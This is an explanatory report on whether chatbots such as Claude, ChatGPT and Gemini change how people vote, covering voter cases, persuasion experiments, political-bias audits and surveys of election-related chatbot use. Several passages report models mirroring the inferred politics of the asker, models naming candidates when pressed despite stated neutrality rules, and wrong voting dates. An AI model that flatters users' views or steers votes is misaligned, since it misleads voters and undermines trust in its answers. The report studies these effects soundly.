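# Whether large language models influence how people vote, and what usage and trust data an estimate would need

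## How a chatbot's answer could reach a vote

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer questions about candidates, parties and ballot measures, and some voters now consult them before they vote. In October 2026 NPR, the US public radio network, described a West Virginia man who went through his ballot with ChatGPT. States United's *AI and Elections* cites a Pew Research Center survey which found that about half of US adults use chatbots for any purpose. It is much harder to establish whether chatbots change votes than to establish that voters consult them, because a person can consult one at length and still vote as he would have anyway.

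The Philadelphia Inquirer's *‘Who should I vote for?’* (2026), a reprinted New York Times report, describes several cases. Mia Taylor, a liberal Democrat, photographed her Los Angeles County ballot and asked Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, whom to vote for. Claude declined to answer. She then asked for links to well-regarded progressive groups and for help with strategic voting, and Claude gave her voter guides and a description of each race. She wanted to stop the Republican candidate for mayor, Spencer Pratt, and Claude recommended voting for the incumbent, Karen Bass, over the council member Nithya Raman.

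### What shapes a political answer

A large language model is a computer program that estimates which word, or piece of a word, is likely to come next in a text. It produces whole paragraphs by adding one word or piece at a time and repeating the estimate on the lengthened text. A chatbot is a product in which the user types messages and such a model writes the replies. The model has no list of endorsements to look up. The answer Taylor read depended on how Anthropic had trained the model, what standing instructions the company had given it, what a web search turned up and how she worded her question.

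A developer first trains a model to predict existing writing, so the way that writing treats parties and politicians can influence the model's answers. The developer then rewards the kinds of answer it wants. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes rewarding Claude for responses that reflect chosen values and traits, including treating different political viewpoints with equal depth and rigour. Fortune (2025) reported that the company has trained for "even-handedness" since early 2024. Anthropic has conceded that no model from any provider is fully politically balanced in every reply.

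A chatbot's standing instructions, known as the system prompt, are a block of text that the operator places ahead of every conversation, normally out of the user's sight. On Claude's own website and apps, the system prompt includes explicit instructions on political neutrality. Anthropic publishes the wording, and its *System Prompts* states that updates to it do not apply to the API, the channel through which other companies and researchers use the model. Those users write their own instructions, which can be very different. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) told one version of Claude to argue that illegal immigrants should be eligible for in-state college tuition, and a later version to argue against raising the federal minimum wage to $15. Slant, the degree to which an answer favours one party, candidate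 or side, therefore depends on the whole setup, and a model's name is a poor guide to it.

Without web search, a model has no information about anyone who entered a race after its training stopped. Anthropic put more than 600 versions of questions about the 2026 US midterms to two of its models, and one searched the web for 92% of them and the other for 95%. Those answers depend heavily on what is online. Yamil Velez, a political scientist at Columbia University, told the New York Times that the tools probably benefit candidates who are more vocal in the local press and on social media. Campaign strategists have begun publishing more material in formats that chatbots handle well, such as bullet points. In a school board race with almost no coverage, a single well-formatted campaign page could plausibly affect a chatbot's answer more than anything in the model's training.

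A chatbot's answer can also depend on how the user words the question. In *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, describes its aim as objectivity by default "with the user in control", and in practice the user's instructions can strongly affect the answer. When a columnist for CommonWealth Beacon asked ChatGPT whom to vote for in Somerville, Massachusetts, in a logged-out session with no personal data, it declined to choose and set out the main candidates. ChatGPT was similarly reluctant when Chris Johnson, a registered Republican in Atlanta who considers himself a libertarian, asked which candidate in Georgia's primary was the most libertarian. When he told it to go by the candidates' voting history, it suggested Brad Raffensperger for governor. Researchers including the political scientist Adam Berinsky are now studying how election answers differ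 between users. They think it is too early for firm conclusions about systematic bias, Hsu reported in *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User*.

### Influence is a comparison

Influence here means the difference between how people vote and how they would have voted without the chatbot's answers. How they would have voted cannot be observed and is easy to overlook.

Ellen, an invented voter, has to choose between Ortiz and Shaw for mayor. She tells a chatbot that she cares most about bus services, it recommends Ortiz, and she votes for Ortiz. She might have already planned to vote for Ortiz, in which case the chatbot changed nothing. Without the chatbot, she might have voted for Shaw, in which case Shaw lost a vote, Ortiz gained one, and the gap between them moved by two. She might have left that line of the ballot blank, in which case Ortiz gained one vote and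 Shaw lost none. Or she might have found the same bus plan in the local newspaper's voter guide and voted for Ortiz because of it. This last case is called substitution, because the chatbot took the place of another source that would have had the same effect. An observer who saw only the advice and the ballot could not tell which of the four cases had occurred.

Whether someone votes with or against a chatbot's recommendation doesn't prove whether its answer influenced them. If the chatbot recommends Ortiz but mentions that Ortiz wants to close a library, and Ellen switches to Shaw for that reason, the answer has influenced her even though she voted against the recommendation.

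Real voters add a further difficulty because their questions push the answers towards agreement. Johnson, a libertarian, asked for the most libertarian candidate, and Taylor, a progressive, asked for progressive sources. David Rand, a Cornell professor who studies AI and political persuasion, noted that these tools tend to mirror their users' biases. Even if chatbots had no influence and only named the candidates who fit people's existing preferences, advice and votes would still match most of the time.

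The comparison also depends on what the voter would have done instead. "It is important to think about what is the alternative," Velez said, adding that most voters are unlikely to spend hours in the county clerk's office. But Rikki Powers, a Democrat in Baltimore, estimated that he spent 20 hours researching his previous vote and one hour with Claude for the 2026 Maryland primary. Without the chatbot, Powers would probably have done a lot of reading, while someone else might have guessed, gone by party label or left the choice blank. The same answer could therefore affect these voters quite differently.

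A chatbot's influence also depends on which choices the voter has yet to make. Robert Siebelink, a Democrat in Corona, California, faced 61 candidates for governor. He narrowed the field to two Democrats, Xavier Becerra and Tom Steyer, asked Claude how to strategise, and chose Becerra. Claude may well have influenced his choice between the two, but it's much less likely to have influenced which party he supported.

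### The links between an answer and a vote

Chen and colleagues start from the political scientist John Zaller's idea that a voter has to receive a message before accepting it. They argue that research on persuasive chatbots has mostly measured whether people accept a message and assumed that they receive it. For chatbots in general, it helps to divide the process into more steps.

The first requirement is exposure, meaning that the voter sees a model's answer about something relevant to their vote. A model that gives lopsided answers about a candidate has no direct effect on people who never ask about politics.

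Chatbots can change an election's result only if the votes they change favour one side overall. If they move a thousand voters towards one candidate and a thousand towards the other, two thousand people vote differently but the result is the same. The changes can favour one side because the chatbots' answers do, or because accurate information happens to help that side. An answer with no slant can still change someone's vote by telling her something true that she didn't know, so influence does not require bias.

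Trust can mean stated trust or reliance, and the two may differ. Stated trust is how accurate or fair people say chatbots are when surveyed. Reliance is how far they change a judgement or choice to fit a chatbot's answer. Powers checked some of Claude's links before he used its summary to fill in his ballot. Jeremiah Hain, a psychotherapist in Los Angeles, let ChatGPT help him choose in several races and said he respected its intelligence, "I guess". Either man might report more trust than the other in a survey.

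Next, the answer has to change an opinion about a candidate, party or measure, as opposed to making the voter surer of what he already thought. Several of the people in the New York Times report said that chatbots let them vote with more confidence, which is compatible with no change in any vote. (Confidence could still matter if it gets people to fill in races they would have skipped.)

The change then has to last until the person votes, which is less likely the earlier the conversation happens. Someone who discusses immigration with a chatbot in August has more than two months to forget the conversation or hear the other side before a November election. Powers filled out his ballot on the spot, so any change had little time to fade.

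The last step is the vote itself. People who have changed their minds may stay at home or vote on other grounds. Researchers also can't directly observe how someone voted, because ballots are secret. Powers had no hesitation about uploading a blank ballot, but said he would never tell an AI how he voted.

These links roughly multiply together, so if any one of them is close to zero, the total is too.

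### Three routes

A voter can encounter a model's output in several ways. In the cases so far, the voter asked a general-purpose chatbot whose maker says that it aims for neutrality. A campaign can also deploy its own chatbot with instructions to persuade people. And a voter can come across AI-made material elsewhere, without using a chatbot.

Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026) describes a campaign chatbot used in the state's April 2026 Supreme Court election. The group Defend Our Courts texted more than 1.1 million voters it had identified as undecided, offering a "virtual assistant" that would answer questions about the liberal candidate, Chris Taylor. Just over 10,000 people replied, or about 1%. Taylor won easily, but her win doesn't show whether the chatbot had any effect. A founder of Convos, the company behind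 the software, said that, unlike ChatGPT and Gemini, it relies only on data from Defend Our Courts. It may therefore not be a typical language-model chatbot. The low reply rate is still relevant, because any campaign that wants to converse with voters this way has to get strangers to reply. OpenAI prohibits using its products for mass campaign messaging for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure.

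Voters also encounter AI-made posts, articles, images and audio outside chatbots. OpenAI believes most people encounter AI content on social media and messaging platforms. The best-known American case is a set of automated phone calls in 2024 that imitated President Biden's voice and told New Hampshire residents to skip the Democratic primary. Voters may not know that a model was involved in such material, and their trust in chatbots has little bearing on its effect.

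The question of whether language models influence votes now chiefly concerns ordinary assistants, which people already use by choice. Much of the experimental evidence, however, comes from studies in which researchers recruited the participants and instructed the chatbots to persuade them. These studies show what a conversation can do when the chatbot is as slanted as possible and exposure is guaranteed. An ordinary assistant will usually be far less slanted, but users who have relied on it for months might trust it more, and a one-off experiment with an unfamiliar chatbot would miss that.

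### Experiments and their units

Nobody can observe how Ellen votes both with and without the chatbot, so a randomised experiment compares groups of people instead. Researchers randomly assign some people to talk to a chatbot and others, the control group, to do something else. If the groups are large, random assignment makes them alike on average in age, party, stubbornness and every other trait. The control group therefore shows roughly what would have happened to the chatbot group without the conversation. Any later difference between the groups must come from the conversation or from luck, and statistics can put limits on how much is luck.

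In their first experiment, Chen and colleagues assigned 5,198 people to four groups. Two groups talked with a chatbot that argued for in-state tuition, which identified itself as an AI to one group and claimed to be human to the other. A third group watched a video of a teacher making the same case, and a placebo group watched a video on an unrelated subject. Everyone then rated three statements about benefits for undocumented immigrants on a five-point scale from disagreement to agreement. People who had talked to a chatbot averaged 0.363 points higher than the placebo group. Five weeks later, the difference was 0.206 among the 3,412 people who answered again.

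A scale point is one step on a rating scale, while a percentage point here is one person in every hundred. On a scale from 1 to 5, which has four steps, 0.363 scale points is about 9% of the full range. The researchers also counted how many people supported the tuition statement at all. The conversation raised that share by about 13 percentage points at first, and a month later the increase was about 5 percentage points. None of these figures is a share of votes, because the experiment did not include a vote.

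Points on a preference scale are easiest to confuse with percentage points of the vote when the scale runs from 0 to 100. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) summarises experiments by Lin and colleagues in which chatbots argued for a candidate in a national election and raised support for that candidate by around 2 to 3 points on such a scale. It also gives a realistic estimate for political advertising, a shift in vote choices of less than one percentage point. The two numbers measure different things, so they don't show that a chatbot is worth several times as many votes as an advertisement. Suppose a hundred people rate their preference from 0 (certain to vote for Shaw) to 100 (certain to vote for Ortiz), and vote for whichever side of 50 they are on. If they all move from 40 to 43, the average rises by 3 points but Ortiz gains no votes. The same 3-point rise gains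 Ortiz a hundred votes if they all move from 49 to 52.

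## What models say about politics and why it does not show influence

Most research on language models and politics involves no voters. Researchers put political questions to a model, score its answers and report which side they favour. This measures expressed opinion, meaning a political position or recommendation that a model produces when prompted, whether or not any voter sees it. The results depend heavily on the method, and even a perfect measurement would not show whether the answers changed anyone's vote.

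### Questionnaires

Researchers most often measure a model's politics with a questionnaire written for people. The model has to pick from fixed answers such as "agree" or "strongly disagree", and the researchers convert its choices into a political position. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (Törnberg and Schimmel, 2026) gave six models three such questionnaires. One consisted of 1,540 questions from Pew surveys that Democrats and Republicans had also answered. All six models leaned left on all three questionnaires. On the Pew questions, their answers were closer to Democrats' than to Republicans' 57–63% of the time.

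The researchers then added the sentence "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question" and left the questions unchanged. On the 500 most partisan questions, the share on which a model was closer to Democrats fell from 70–77% to 14–43%. Identifying as a progressive Democrat raised it only to 85–93%. Törnberg and Schimmel think the models had already been treating the anonymous asker as someone who wanted left-leaning answers. When they asked the models which answer that person wanted to hear, the models picked the Democratic one 75% of the time. A model could also take the added sentence as an instruction to play a conservative Republican, which would exaggerate the shift. Either way, a left-leaning score on an anonymous prompt is a poor guide to what a chatbot tells a conservative who has mentioned his politics.

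Models' political positions can also differ between abstract questions and concrete decisions. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Barmettler (2026) asked nine leading models to vote yes or no on 48 Swiss national referendum proposals. Barmettler also gave 66 models the questionnaire from Smartvote, a Swiss voting advice application that uses a published method to match users' policy answers to party positions. The models generally agreed most with left-wing parties on Smartvote, but most of the nine agreed most with a centrist party on the referendums. A model's questionnaire position didn't predict its referendum position. Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, voted yes on only 3 of the 48 proposals and was about equally negative towards progressive and conservative ones.

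In the referendum test, GPT-5.4 matched the actual Swiss outcome in 47 of 48 cases, but the votes go back to 2021, so the model may have been partly recalling results from its training data. Some answers also changed with the language of the question. GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in German, French, Italian and Romansh 98% of the time, but a model from the French company Mistral did so only 50% of the time.

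Fixed answers probably cause some of this instability. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) notes that models can tend to agree with a statement whatever its content. A questionnaire with more left-wing than right-wing statements would make such a model look left-wing. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) covers eight models in 14 languages and concludes that one pass through a questionnaire is not enough, because wording, language and answer format can all change the result. The literature review in *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026) adds the order of the answer options and the model version to these factors.

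Researchers can measure a model's political positions more reliably by asking the same thing many times. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (*What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, 2025) took 239 statements from European voting advice applications and wrote each in six ways, including a negation and a version with the opposite meaning. They paired each version with 12 sets of instructions and sampled each pairing 30 times, for 2,160 answers per statement. A model scores close to 1 on an issue if it consistently supports a policy, close to −1 if it consistently opposes it, and close to 0 if its answers vary. Across eight policy issues, the models' scores correlated strongly (0.88) with the positions in their training text. The models were small and had public training data, and a correlation over eight issues can't prove that the text caused the models' positions.

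Wording may matter less than these studies suggest. Barmettler cites work by Sakhawat and colleagues in which the choice of model explained over 90% of the variation in scores and phrasing under 2%. If that holds generally, questionnaires can rank models fairly well, even though any one model's position on the scale remains doubtful.

### Open questions and human judges

Some newer tests use open questions and judge the text of the reply, because voters don't usually ask a chatbot to choose between "agree" and "strongly disagree". OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 prompts, with five questions on each of 100 topics, worded from charged liberal to charged conservative. A second model grades each reply on five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, stating political opinions as the model's own, covering one side more than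 the other, and refusing to discuss politics without good reason.

Replies to neutral or mildly slanted prompts showed little or no bias, while replies to emotionally charged prompts showed a moderate amount. Charged liberal prompts produced more bias than charged conservative ones. On a bias scale from 0 to 1, the worst score was 0.138, for the older model o3, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias.

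This last figure is a share of all responses, including recipes and computer code. If one response in a hundred concerned politics, nearly 1% of the political ones could be biased and the overall share would still be below 0.01%. The test also leaves out web search, and an OpenAI model grades the responses using OpenAI's definition of objectivity.

Anthropic runs a similar test before each launch and reported scores of 95% and 96% for two of its 2026 models. A model would score poorly if it defended one position at length and the opposing one in a single sentence.

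People with opposing views can judge the answers instead. For *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked each of 7,434 Americans for their position on four of 20 contested issues. For each issue, participants then rated one AI answer to a question adapted from Reddit, without knowing which model had written it. The researchers define the most neutral answer in two steps. First, they discard any answer if another has higher approval from one side and at least equal approval from the other. From the remaining answers, they choose the one with the smallest gap in approval between the two sides.

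| Answer | Approval, conservative side (0 to 1) | Approval, liberal side (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT, default | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Llama, default | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Gemini, default | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Claude, default | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Grok, default | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| GPT, told to give both sides | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| GPT, told to argue the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT, told to argue the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |

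Liberals liked the default answers of four of the five models more than conservatives did. The gap for GPT was 0.12, a little under half the gap for its deliberately one-sided answers. The lean varied by issue, and on school vouchers conservatives liked most of the default answers more than liberals did. This is probably the best evidence that the lean is more than a quirk of questionnaires, because the questions were realistic and the participants came from both sides. But the study measured whether participants liked an answer, not whether reading it changed their minds, and they were reading replies to questions that someone else had asked.

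### Answers over the course of a campaign

A test result also applies only to the date of the test, because a model's answers can change. For *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) questioned 12 models almost daily from July to November 2024. They wrote 573 questions and asked each in 22 variations, for a total of 12,606. Some variations added an instruction such as "explain your reasoning", and others a fact about the user, such as "I am a Democrat" or "I am Hispanic". Campaign events should not have affected the answers to some questions, so if those answers changed, the cause was probably a change to the model or the software around it.

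The models' answers changed both gradually and in sudden jumps. Some jumps coincided with updates developers had announced, and others had no known explanation. Most were mild, but they persisted across many questions. All the models analysed were sensitive to facts about the user to some degree, Gemini models the most and GPT models the least. When asked to match adjectives to candidates, the models most often linked Trump with "divisive" and "corrupt" and Harris with "compassionate" and "honorable".

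Many of the models refused to predict the winner, so Cen and colleagues inferred a prediction from the models' other answers. Suppose a model predicts that 40% of Harris voters, 60% of Trump voters and 52% of all voters will name the economy as their main concern. With only two candidates, those numbers are consistent only if Trump voters make up 60% of the electorate. The same model's answers implied a Harris win on one question and a Trump win on another. It is hard to say that such a model has a view about the election in the way a pundit does.

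The 12 models are now out of date, but the timing problem remains. An estimate of influence needs the answers voters got on the days they asked, which a single test in June can't provide.

### Developers' rules and the tests before the midterms

Giving an opinion on tax policy is different from recommending a candidate, and developers have been more cautious about recommendations. Before the 2024 election, OpenAI announced that it had told ChatGPT to "not express political preferences or recommend candidates even when asked explicitly". Atkinson and Saproza (2026), in *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*, quote this rule and report that the models they tried would usually recommend someone when pressed. In its statement for the 2026 elections, OpenAI gives no explicit rule of this kind but promises that its model will not manipulate users or hide relevant facts to nudge them. Anthropic says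 it wants Claude's answers to help people reach their own conclusions, which doesn't clearly rule out the strategic advice that Claude gave the Los Angeles voter Mia Taylor.

In *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms*, Bernard (2026) found that Google's elections statement did not discuss bias. In a quick test, Google's search page still left out AI answers on elections, but the Gemini chatbot responded to such questions. xAI had no clear elections policy, and Bernard cites a San Francisco Standard report that the company's chatbot readily endorses candidates. OpenAI and Anthropic both count a refusal to discuss some political topics as a fault in their bias tests, so a developer that wants a good score has a reason to limit its chatbot's refusals.

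*What AI Models Are Saying to Voters Ahead of the Midterms*, by the marketing firm Evertune, reports that none of six chatbots and AI search tools, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity, named a candidate when asked "who should I vote for". This is compatible with the cases in which ChatGPT and Claude did suggest a name, because those voters had kept asking, with more specific requests. A test that asks only one blunt question will make chatbots look more cautious than a persistent voter finds them. Refusals also differ between models from the same company. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 98% of Barmettler's referendum questions in German, while Atkinson and Saproza did not have this problem with Gemini 3 Flash.

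Other tests before the midterms checked the quality of chatbots' election answers. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports a Forum AI study in which four chatbots' election answers failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources 90% of the time. That figure combines three kinds of failure, so it doesn't measure bias on its own. Nearly 36% of the answers contained a factual error. In *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) tested six models on voting procedures and on false claims about elections, such as claims about voter fraud. No model endorsed the false claims more than 4% of the time. The researchers tested five of the six models through the API, which may lack the consumer apps' safeguards, and asked each question only once, with no chat history.

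### Gemini's advice to 6,022 Germans

In Atkinson and Saproza's November 2026 study, the model had to name a party, which brings the test closer to voting than any questionnaire. They used a survey taken after Germany's 2025 federal election and kept the 6,022 respondents who said they had voted. Each respondent had given a position from 1 to 11 on three issues (taxes and social services, immigration, and climate versus growth) and rated the importance of each from 1 to 5. The researchers uploaded these numbers to Gemini 3 Flash in batches of 20 people and asked which party each person should vote for. They did not give the model anyone's age, education or usual party.

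To judge the advice, they calculated how well each party fits each voter:

$$\text{Congruence}_j = -\sum_i w_i\,|x_i - z_{ij}|$$

Here $x_i$ is the voter's position on issue $i$, $z_{ij}$ is the position of party $j$, and $w_i$ is how important the issue is to the voter. The party positions come from a 2024 survey of political experts. A perfect match scores zero, and disagreement lowers the score more when the issue is important to the voter. The researchers call this the expert model. It recommends the party with the highest score and stands in for a conventional voting advice application.

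Suppose an invented voter is at 9 on immigration (on the restrictive side) with importance 5, at 6 on climate with importance 2, and at 6 on taxes with importance 3. On each issue, a party loses points equal to its distance from the voter multiplied by the issue's importance. Party A is at 10, 9 and 8, so it scores −(5 + 6 + 6) = −17. Party B is at 7, 6 and 7, so it scores −(10 + 0 + 3) = −13, and the expert model recommends B. If a chatbot placed B slightly softer on immigration, at 6 instead of 7, B would score −18 and the recommendation would change to A.

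Gemini and the expert model chose the same party for just under 70% of respondents. They differed most on the far-right AfD, which Gemini recommended to 29% of respondents and the expert model to 19–20%. Just under 15% reported having voted for it. The left-wing party Die Linke got under 2% of Gemini's recommendations and 5% of the expert model's. Most of the extra AfD recommendations went to people for whom the expert model chose the centre-right CDU/CSU or the liberal FDP, so these disagreements were mostly between parties on the same side of politics.

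When the researchers ran everything again, 85% of respondents got the same party as before and the overall shares barely changed, so the excess was not an accident of one run. Its cause is unclear. The AfD may appear more often in the training text than the smaller parties do, or Gemini may place the CDU/CSU further from anti-immigration voters than the experts do, as in the example of Party B. The expert model is also an imperfect benchmark, since it uses only three issues and leaves out a party's record in government and the stigma of voting for the AfD.

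### From slanted advice to a changed vote

None of the 6,022 respondents saw Gemini's advice, and all of them had already voted, so the advice had no influence on them, however slanted it was. The same slant could change a vote in a future election only if several other conditions were met.

A model's slant can influence a voter only if the voter asks a question that brings it out. Few people will describe themselves to a chatbot as a 9 out of 11 on immigration. Most will ask in ordinary words, perhaps about pensions or a local candidate, and the tilt towards the AfD might then be smaller, larger or absent.

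The voter also has to receive that answer. The researchers told Gemini to write one party name and nothing else. An ordinary chatbot might compare three parties or decline to choose, and earlier conversations could change its answer. Even with an identical prompt, about one respondent in seven got a different party on the second run.

The voter also has to believe the answer enough to act on it. Someone who has voted for the CDU for thirty years and hears that the AfD suits him better may conclude that the chatbot is wrong. Only experiments with real people, not the study, can show how often that would happen, and so far such experiments have mostly measured opinions on issues and candidates rather than votes.

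Many voters will already agree with the advice. Just over a third of the respondents had voted for the party that Gemini picked. Of the 29 percentage points of AfD recommendations, at most 15 can have gone to people who reported voting AfD, so at least 14 went to people who had voted for someone else. In practice, the advice could match users' existing choices more often than this, because users often reveal which side they are on. *LLMs as voting advice machines* tested models with invented American voters who described their own leanings, and all 700 recommendations matched those leanings.

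Finally, there is substitution. A CDU voter who switches to the AfD after consulting Gemini might have switched after using the Wahl-O-Mat, Germany's best-known voting advice application, or after an argument with his brother. The right size for the slant depends on this alternative. Compared with how people actually voted, Gemini recommended the AfD to 14 more people in every hundred. Compared with the expert model, which resembles the Wahl-O-Mat, the excess is about 10. (Whether voting advice applications change many votes themselves is a separate question.)

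Evidence that Gemini favours the AfD does not show that Gemini wins votes for the AfD, but tests of slant still seem useful. If 100,000 people like these respondents voted for the party Gemini recommended instead of the one the expert model recommended, the AfD would gain about 10,000 votes. The study does not measure whether the real number of such people is closer to 100,000 or 100, but its results suggest that the number is worth finding out. A widely used chatbot can make the same mistake with everyone who asks, whereas the errors in advice from friends and relatives vary and partly cancel out. Chatbot users also can't inspect the method behind the advice, as Wahl-O-Mat users can.

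A neutral-looking answer doesn't show a lack of influence either, because it can still change a vote. By the three-issue measure, following Gemini's advice would have moved just over half of the respondents to a party that fitted them better and just over 12% to one that fitted them worse. The predicted gain was 43% larger for people with the least interest in politics than for those with the most. Even accurate advice could therefore move a lot of votes. After reading Gemini's default answer on the minimum wage, one participant in the study by Stray and colleagues wrote, "I didn't think of it that way before."

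Answers about how to vote can also affect who votes. In the tests by de la Fuente and colleagues, Meta's chatbot twice gave the date of the midterms as November 4, a day late. A voter who trusted that answer and planned to vote in person on election day would have missed her chance to vote, whichever party she supported. Across the six models, 12% of the English answers about voting procedures were outdated or wrong, compared with 18% of the Spanish ones. If people who ask in Spanish favour one party, that party could lose more votes to these mistakes than its opponent, even if none of the answers expressed a political opinion.

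## How many voters ask chatbots about elections

In the weeks before the 2026 midterms, 8% of US adults, roughly 20 million people, said they were using AI chatbots for information related to the elections (Van Green, 2026, *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*). The Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organisation, surveyed 5,273 adults from October 12 to 18.

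*Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026), from the local news site FingerLakes1.com, lists these users' purposes, of which each person could name more than one. Seventy-six percent wanted candidates' positions on issues, 71% wanted to check something they had heard or read elsewhere, and 65% wanted to know about candidates' lives and careers. Forty percent wanted suggestions about how to decide whom to vote for, and 40% wanted practical information such as where to vote.

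The best available estimate is that about 3% of American adults (40% of 8%) asked a chatbot for something like voting advice. The estimate is rough because only 427 people in the sample used chatbots for election information. Allowing for sampling error, the true share could be from about 2% to 4%.

Pew also finished interviewing more than two weeks before election day, so its survey could miss people who don't look up the candidates until they have a ballot to fill in. Rikki Powers, the Baltimore Democrat who filled out his primary ballot with Claude's help, is an example of this kind of user. The final share was probably somewhat higher than 8%. A survey taken after the vote would show the final share, but none seems to have appeared by early December.

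### How the question changes the answer

Other surveys give figures from 7% to 49% for what sounds like the same behaviour. Much of the spread comes from the questions.

Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, surveyed 2,499 eligible UK voters in the four days after the general election of July 4, 2024. When asked which sources they had used in the past four weeks "to find out about UK political issues or current affairs", 9% chose AI chatbots, compared with 54% for television and 29% for internet search. Respondents were also asked whether they had gone to a chatbot for information or advice on any of several topics. Among chatbot users, 32% chose "UK current affairs or political issues (including information about the UK general election)", which works out at 13% of eligible voters.

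The 32% and the 13% describe the same people, first as a share of chatbot users and then as a share of everyone who could vote. These two kinds of share are easy to confuse. A photo caption in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026) gives 42% as the share of chatbot users who use them to search for information. In Pew's data, 42% is the share of all adults who do so, and the share of chatbot users is 86%.

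The gap between 9% and 13% has a different cause. About three in ten of the people who had asked a chatbot about politics apparently did not think of it when they listed their sources. Seeing the topic named may have reminded them, or they may not have thought of asking ChatGPT a single question as using a source. Both figures also cover more than the election. Someone who asked only about the war in Ukraine would count, so the researchers somewhat overstate the case when they describe what the 13% were looking for as "relevant to their electoral choice". The inclusion of other political topics probably explains why the British figure for 2024 is higher than the American one for 2026, although chatbot use has grown a lot in between.

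In the week before Scotland's parliamentary election of May 2026, the polling company Survation asked people there whether they used chatbots for election-related purposes. Luxton, Frelin and colleagues (2026) report in *From chatbots to the ballotbox* that 71% of respondents never did. Around one in ten used them to research parties' policies, learn about candidates or leaders, or check political claims. Seven percent used one to help them decide whom to vote for, over twice the American figure of 3%. The difference may be real, but Pew's 3% includes only people who had first said they were using chatbots for election information. The article's text also gives no sample size for the Scottish survey, so it's hard to know how reliable the 7% is.

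Verasight, an American polling firm, asked people to pick their reasons for using chatbots to learn about politics in *Views on AI in elections* (2026). The question presumes that people do this, and those who don't had to pick "never", as 56% did. The other 44% gave a reason, as did about 35% of people aged 65 and over. But a few weeks earlier, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) found in *Americans and AI 2026* that only about a quarter of that age group used chatbots for anything at all. At least some of the older people who gave Verasight a reason probably don't use chatbots to learn about politics.

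Asking people how often they use chatbots also yields more reported users than asking whether they use them. In February, Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026) asked chatbot users whether they ever used one "to get news", and those who said yes made up 13% of all adults. In August, Pew asked how often people got news this way. *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* (Haner, 2026) reports that 3% answered "often", 12% "sometimes" and 20% "rarely", a total of 35%. Growth can't explain the jump, because the same scale had already produced 25% in August 2025, before Pew asked the yes-or-no question. Many people will choose "rarely" on a scale when they would have answered no to the simpler question.

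The table adds three further surveys. AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026), from a polling centre that the Associated Press runs with the research organisation NORC, has questions about information on the government. *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026), from the newsletter caucusai, reports a poll by the firm Change Research on what voters expected to do. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), from a journalism research centre at Oxford, covers more than 40 countries and territories.

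| Survey | When and whom | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van Green | Oct 2026, 5,273 US adults | Using chatbots for information related to the 2026 elections | 8% |
| Luxton and colleagues | May 2026, Scotland | Using chatbots for election-related purposes | 29% ever, 7% to help decide their vote |
| Luettgau and colleagues | July 2024, 2,499 eligible UK voters | Politics or current affairs, past four weeks | 9% as a source, 13% as a topic |
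| caucusai | May 2026, 1,892 US registered voters | Likelihood of using a chatbot to learn about candidates | 15% very or somewhat likely |
| Verasight | March 2026, 1,000 US adults | Reason for using chatbots to get informed about politics | 44% gave a reason |
| AP-NORC | July–Aug 2026, 1,036 US adults | How often they get information about the government from a chatbot | 22% at least weekly, 49% ever |
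| Haner | Aug 2026, US adults | How often they get news from chatbots | 15% at least sometimes, 35% ever |
| Reuters Institute | 2026, over 40 countries and territories | Using chatbots for news | 10% weekly, 1% as main source |
| Pew Research Center | Feb 2026, 5,119 US adults | Ever using a chatbot | 49% for anything, 13% for news |

Figures about elections specifically are the most useful for estimating influence on votes. AP-NORC's 49% could include someone who only asked how to renew a passport. The only figures here from outside the United States and Britain are for news in general, and many people who follow the news through a chatbot may never ask it about a candidate.

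These numbers also go out of date quickly. In AP-NORC's surveys, the share of respondents who never get information about the government from a chatbot fell from 69% to 51% in two years. The Reuters Institute's weekly figure rose from 7% to 10% in one year. As a precedent, caucusai cites the early internet, which 4% of American voters used for political information in 1996 and 29% in 2004.

### Memory and samples

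All of these figures depend on people reporting their own behaviour correctly. They may forget a short exchange, or think one from the spring happened last week. Since 63% of Verasight's respondents were uncomfortable with the idea of a chatbot helping them choose a candidate, some of those who had asked for such help may not have admitted it.

When few people do something, mistaken yes answers distort a survey's result more than forgetting does. Suppose 6% of adults ask chatbots about an election, and 2% of everyone else say they do, perhaps because they clicked carelessly or mistook a search engine's summary for a chatbot. The mistaken answers add nearly 2 percentage points, bringing the result to about 8%, so about a quarter of the apparent users are not real users. If one in ten real users forgets, the result falls by only 0.6 points. No survey here compared people's answers with their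 chat histories, so the real error rates are unknown.

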